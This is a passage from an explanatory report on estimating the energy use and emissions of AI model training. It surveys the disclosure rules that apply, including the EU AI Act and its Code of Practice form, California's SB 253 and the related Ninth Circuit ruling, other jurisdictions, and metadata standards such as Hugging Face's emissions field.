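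| Average chip power | 350 to 628 watts for DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 |
| Other computing equipment | Left out, or counted as for Olmo 3 | 1.7 |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Hardware manufacture | Left out, or counted as for GPT-4 | 1.3 |

Location is the largest unknown in an emissions estimate that starts from known GPU-hours and covers only the final training run. For a closed model, the undisclosed GPU-hours and experiments also matter a great deal. Location has little effect on an estimate of electricity use, for which GPU-hours are the most important figure.

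Because the factors are multiplied together, the highest estimate can be almost 30 times the lowest when a developer discloses neither the GPU-hours nor the location, even if everything else is known. Chip power, other equipment and PUE matter less because, unlike the location or length of a training run, they can be estimated from measurements by projects that used similar hardware, such as Olmo 3.

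Development compute is the hardest of these facts to estimate from outside. Chip purchases, permits and satellite images can reveal a data centre's location and size, but not which jobs ran there. If DeepSeek named the site where it trained V3, outsiders could greatly narrow the range of 366 to 2,196 tonnes, but they still couldn't tell how much computing its experiments had taken.

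## What do laws and standards require developers to disclose?

Developers know most of the facts that outsiders struggle to estimate, so a law could require developers to publish them. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union has binding rules on disclosing the energy use of individual AI models. Developers there give the figures to regulators, who must keep them confidential, so the public doesn't see them.

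### The EU AI Act

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to keep technical documentation for it, wherever the training took place. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computing used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the energy use can estimate it from the computing resources used.

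The energy entry is in a list about how the developer made the model, so Ebert and colleagues doubt that it covers the energy used to answer requests. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), the European Parliament's position of June 2023 had stronger climate aims, but negotiators weakened them, particularly on the energy used to run models. For "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, developers must document training compute but not energy.

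The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a form for this documentation. The Code is voluntary. Most major AI companies have signed it, but Ebert and colleagues point out that a signatory can leave at any time and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
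|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy | MWh, to two significant figures | Same | – |
| Method for training energy | About 100 words | Same | – |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | – |
| Energy for answering requests | Only the computing for a benchmark task | Same | – |

Regulators receive information from the form only on request. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has to specify the entries it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after a model reaches the market, so the AI Office could check how a figure changed when a developer continued training after the first release.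 The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't commit them to it.

The form has no entry for emissions, water, PUE or the location of the training run. Its energy entry doesn't define "training" or list the equipment to count. For a project like Olmo 3, a developer could enter about 930 MWh by counting the chips in the final runs, or about 12,000 MWh by counting whole buildings and including all the experiments and synthetic data. Either number would meet the requirement for two significant figures, and only the description of the method would explain the difference.

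A company that modifies someone else's model, and so becomes the provider of the new version, documents only its own modification and names the original model. *Position* proposed a similar record of lineage for model cards, but the public can't use this documentation to add up the footprint of a family of models.

The most disputed part of the form is an exemption that lets a developer enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate the figure because a computing or hardware supplier hasn't provided critical information. The developer should still state what kind of information it lacks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violates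 the Act and makes the duty to disclose energy use unenforceable.

The legal argument looks strong, because the Act already lets a developer that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from computing resources. The practical damage may be smaller, because developers enter their chip-days elsewhere in the same form, and a regulator can estimate energy use from those. The form's example, 400,000 days on A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s, comes to about 7,200 MWh at the chips' rated power. The AI Office could do the same calculation for a developer that had entered "N/A" for energy use, if it asked for the chip-days.

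According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission answered the complaint by saying it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*) and closed it in October. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome, which, as the title indicates, was encouragement and not an order.

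Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give it some means of enforcing developers' duty to keep the documentation and hand it over on request. They don't give the public access to developers' energy figures, which the Act doesn't require developers to publish.

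Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Green Software Foundation, an industry non-profit, notes that this category depends mainly on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each training token, which puts the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold. The Olmo project, which has the fullest public accounts, is therefore probably exempt. The largest commercial developers have to record their energy use but don't have to make it public.

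The Act also allows the Commission to set a common method for calculating energy use. Until it does, developers are supposed to describe their own method on the form. In spring 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence through a consultation that ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the consultation covered training and use, as well as which data are available to companies, and was meant to support a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

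### European rules for buildings and companies

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to send a range of sustainability indicators to an EU database, where the public can see only aggregates. The threshold equals the rated power of about 49 Nvidia H100 servers, which hold just under 400 chips. The operator of a cluster like the one used to pretrain Olmo 3, which had 1,024 chips, would have to report if it were in Europe.

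A data centre's total reveals little about any one model. Lucie accounted for about 5% of the work done by one group of chips at the Jean Zay computing centre, which nobody could have worked out from the centre's electricity bill. The directive also doesn't apply to data centres outside the EU, such as Colossus in Memphis. The operator's data can still help a tenant calculate its own footprint.

More of this information may become public for individual sites. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) describes a proposed label that draws on data that operators already report. The European Commission posted its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. An outsider who knew where a developer had trained a model could use such a label in place of a national average, but the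 AI Act doesn't require developers to publish the location.

Requirements for company-wide reporting, by contrast, have weakened. Marketplace credits EU disclosure rules for the overall carbon figures that Google and Microsoft publish. But in December 2025, the European Parliament agreed to an amendment that, according to Ebert and colleagues, significantly reduced the scope and obligations of the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. The directive never required figures for individual models, which limits the amendment's effect on disclosure about training.

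### California's SB 253

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) applies to public and private US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Marketplace reports that this covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI companies. The first scope 1 and scope 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026. Marketplace's article on the deadline, published six days later, gives no emissions figures for OpenAI or Anthropic.

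One day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge from several business associations, which argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how the court treated different parts of the law.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech, which governments have more freedom to regulate. These disclosures are facts about a company's own operations that investors can use to judge risk, and the majority found that requiring them probably meets the standard for commercial speech. The majority wrote that scope 3 emissions concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain". The court held that requiring companies to disclose them compels noncommercial speech and so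 faces a much stricter test, which the requirement probably fails because the link between scope 3 emissions and investment decisions is too weak.

The ruling decides only which claims are likely to succeed, so the case continues. A lower court must now consider whether the scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the court could suspend the whole law, including the reports that companies have just filed. WilmerHale expected further appeals, and Supreme Court review is possible.

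A scope 2 report can omit most of the emissions of a developer that rents its computing, since its training emissions normally fall under scope 3. Suppose a developer buys 2,000 MWh of electricity for its offices, and its rented data centres use 5 million MWh. At 0.35 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, its scope 2 report would show 700 tonnes and omit 1.75 million. A developer that did the same work in its own data centres would have to report nearly all of those emissions.

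The court's reasoning about diffuse conduct by third parties fits rented computing rather badly, because a developer that rents a cluster chooses the supplier, decides what runs on the chips and often keeps them for months. But SB 253 requires companies to report scope 3 emissions from their whole chain of suppliers and customers, and the court judged that requirement as a whole. A narrower law covering only the electricity used by rented servers would be easier to defend as concerning the company's own operations, though a court might not accept that argument.

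### Other jurisdictions

California also has an AI transparency law, AB 2013, in effect since January 2026. Developers have to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and volume, but they don't have to disclose the energy or computing they used.

Ebert and colleagues describe a federal retreat from disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission has stopped enforcing its climate disclosure rules, and a presidential order aims to override state laws on AI. Ebert and colleagues also call recent environmental bills in Congress largely symbolic because of political polarisation. Supporters of disclosure have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, which places no duties on developers unless Congress passes it.

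| Jurisdiction | Approach, according to Ebert and colleagues |
|---|---|
| European Union | Mandatory reporting for data centres and, in part, for models |
| United States | Voluntary at federal level; general environmental law applies to facilities |
| China | Mandatory efficiency standards for facilities, without public reporting |
| Japan | Mandatory energy reporting by large users, including data centres |
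| Singapore, UAE, Brazil | Mandatory rules for the whole economy, with voluntary guidance for the sector |
| United Kingdom, Canada | Hands-off, with little emphasis on disclosure |
| India | No unified policy yet |

Most of these rules apply to facilities, so they can miss even large differences between models. Japan wants data centres to reach a PUE of 1.4 by 2030 and can fine operators that don't comply. A data centre could meet that target while its tenants ran five times as many experiments as they needed, because the PUE would stay the same.

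Ebert and colleagues warn that developers could also move their computing to places with weaker rules. The AI Act limits this for models sold in Europe because its disclosure duty applies wherever the data centre is. California's law covers only US entities, so a developer such as DeepSeek could train a model of any size without having to report under it.

The survey's main recommendation is that the EU extend its rules to cover the use of models as well as their training, and make the results public. Ebert and colleagues also want developers to state where they process users' requests and whether the power comes from the grid or a private source. Disclosing both would be at least as useful for training, since location alone can change an emissions estimate about sixfold.

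### Standards and metadata

A disclosure law produces comparable figures only if developers calculate them in the same way. *Beyond Counting Carbon* (Cook, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing frameworks for assessing AI's carbon impact and identified principles that most of them share. Recalculating a published case study to follow those principles changed the result a great deal, and the estimate was highly sensitive to choices of method.

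Their subject was the net impact of AI, which includes benefits as well as harms and is harder to estimate than a training footprint. But training figures also depend on the counting method. Six common methods give totals from 933 to 2,273 MWh for Olmo 3's final runs, using the same GPU-hours.

Existing standards cover parts of the footprint calculation. ISO's standard for PUE covers a data center's energy overhead, and the GHG Protocol's rules cover companies' emissions inventories. The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity specification, which ISO published as an international standard in 2024, divides a program's emissions from electricity and hardware by a unit of use, such as one request. This rate helps developers compare two versions of a service, but it doesn't determine how many failed runs to include in a model's training footprint.

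Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, quotes a provision of the AI Act that requires the European Commission to ask standards bodies for work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Arcep suggests that such standards could include a common framework for measuring environmental impact. The Act also encourages voluntary codes on efficient design and training, but the Green Software Foundation thinks their effect is significantly limited because they are voluntary.

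Ebert and colleagues want the EU to build on AI Energy Score, the benchmark Salesforce helped develop. It runs different models on the same tasks and hardware, so its results are comparable. This approach can't work for training, because nobody is going to retrain a frontier model on standard hardware to measure its energy use. A training standard has to rely on the developer's own records, so it must specify which records to keep.

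Developers can already publish the result on Hugging Face by adding a field called "co2_eq_emissions" to the machine-readable part of the model card. The field holds the emissions figure, the source of the calculation, the type of training (pretraining or fine-tuning), the location and the hardware. It has no place for GPU-hours, energy or water, so a reader can't repeat the calculation from it. Irani would like Hugging Face to add training duration, and later energy and water.

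Hugging Face also displays emissions figures that don't follow its own format. It lists 149 kilograms for DistilGPT2, for example, but the Green Web Foundation's directory shows an error because its software can't read the entry. An automatic format check when a developer uploads a model card would prevent this.

The foundation's other format, carbon.txt, is a small text file that an organisation places on its own website, with links to its environmental documents. Since version 0.5, these can include model cards, and the foundation's software follows each link and extracts the emissions field. If OpenAI or Mistral adopted the format, anyone could look up their figures at a predictable address. But the file only points to figures that a developer has already published, and the software checks their format but not their accuracy. The foundation hasn't yet decided how companies that only use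 a model should list it.

Irani hopes that buyers will use these files to follow the International Telecommunication Union's guidelines on AI's environmental impact, which include advice on choosing a model. Very few developers have filled in the fields so far, but they would have a commercial reason to do so if customers started asking for data on the environmental footprint of training before signing a contract.

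### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Reporting takes more work when the law requires more detail. For the energy used to answer requests, Ebert and colleagues accept that developers may find it onerous to report query volumes and how energy use varies across prompts. A single yearly total would be easier to report, but outsiders couldn't check whether it was plausible. Similarly, a single megawatt-hour figure for training is easy to report, but readers can check it only if the developer also discloses the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the PUE.

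Much of the information already exists. Barnaby Lynch of Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software, told Marketplace that companies can start with records such as energy bills. This is easier for companies with their own meters than for tenants, and Watershed has a commercial interest in making reporting sound manageable. Legislators have also exempted many small developers, through SB 253's revenue threshold and the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. An exemption based on the amount of computing used would target small developers better than one based on the licence, because a small company with a closed model must report the same energy information as Google.

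Companies' concern about revealing secrets to competitors is harder to address. Ebert and colleagues argue that competitors could not reconstruct a model's hardware and software from its energy use, because consumption also depends on the model's design, how the company groups requests, its cooling system and many other undisclosed factors. They make this argument about the energy used to answer requests and the location of computing. It is less convincing for training, because rivals could roughly estimate the scale of a run from a figure in megawatt-hours.

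The EU lets only regulators see the figures. This protects developers, but researchers can't use the data or find mistakes in it. Ebert and colleagues propose that the Act give approved researchers a right of access, similar to one in the EU's law on online platforms, and allow consumer groups to request the information. Another possible compromise is already used in the Code's own form, where developers give the AI Office a model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, but give companies that build on the model only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Developers could publish training energy as a range too. Competitors would learn little that they couldn't guess from a range of 1,000 to 5,000 MWh, and the public would at least know the order of magnitude.

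In the United States, a disclosure mandate also has to comply with the First Amendment. The business associations argued that California should have limited SB 253 to listed companies or estimated the emissions itself. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments for scope 1 and 2 emissions. It also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting of these two scopes. This is some evidence that disclosure changes what companies do, but the studies cover reporting by whole companies, so they don't show that a training figure on a model card would have the same effect.

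A law that required developers to disclose the energy use of each training run would be similar in some ways to the part of SB 253 that the court accepted, since it would require a fact about the company's own work and not an opinion on climate policy. The connection with investors would be weaker, because a state would have to explain why they need a separate figure for each model when they already have the company's total. That explanation would be easier to defend for a developer whose main business is training models than for one that also runs shops and a delivery fleet.
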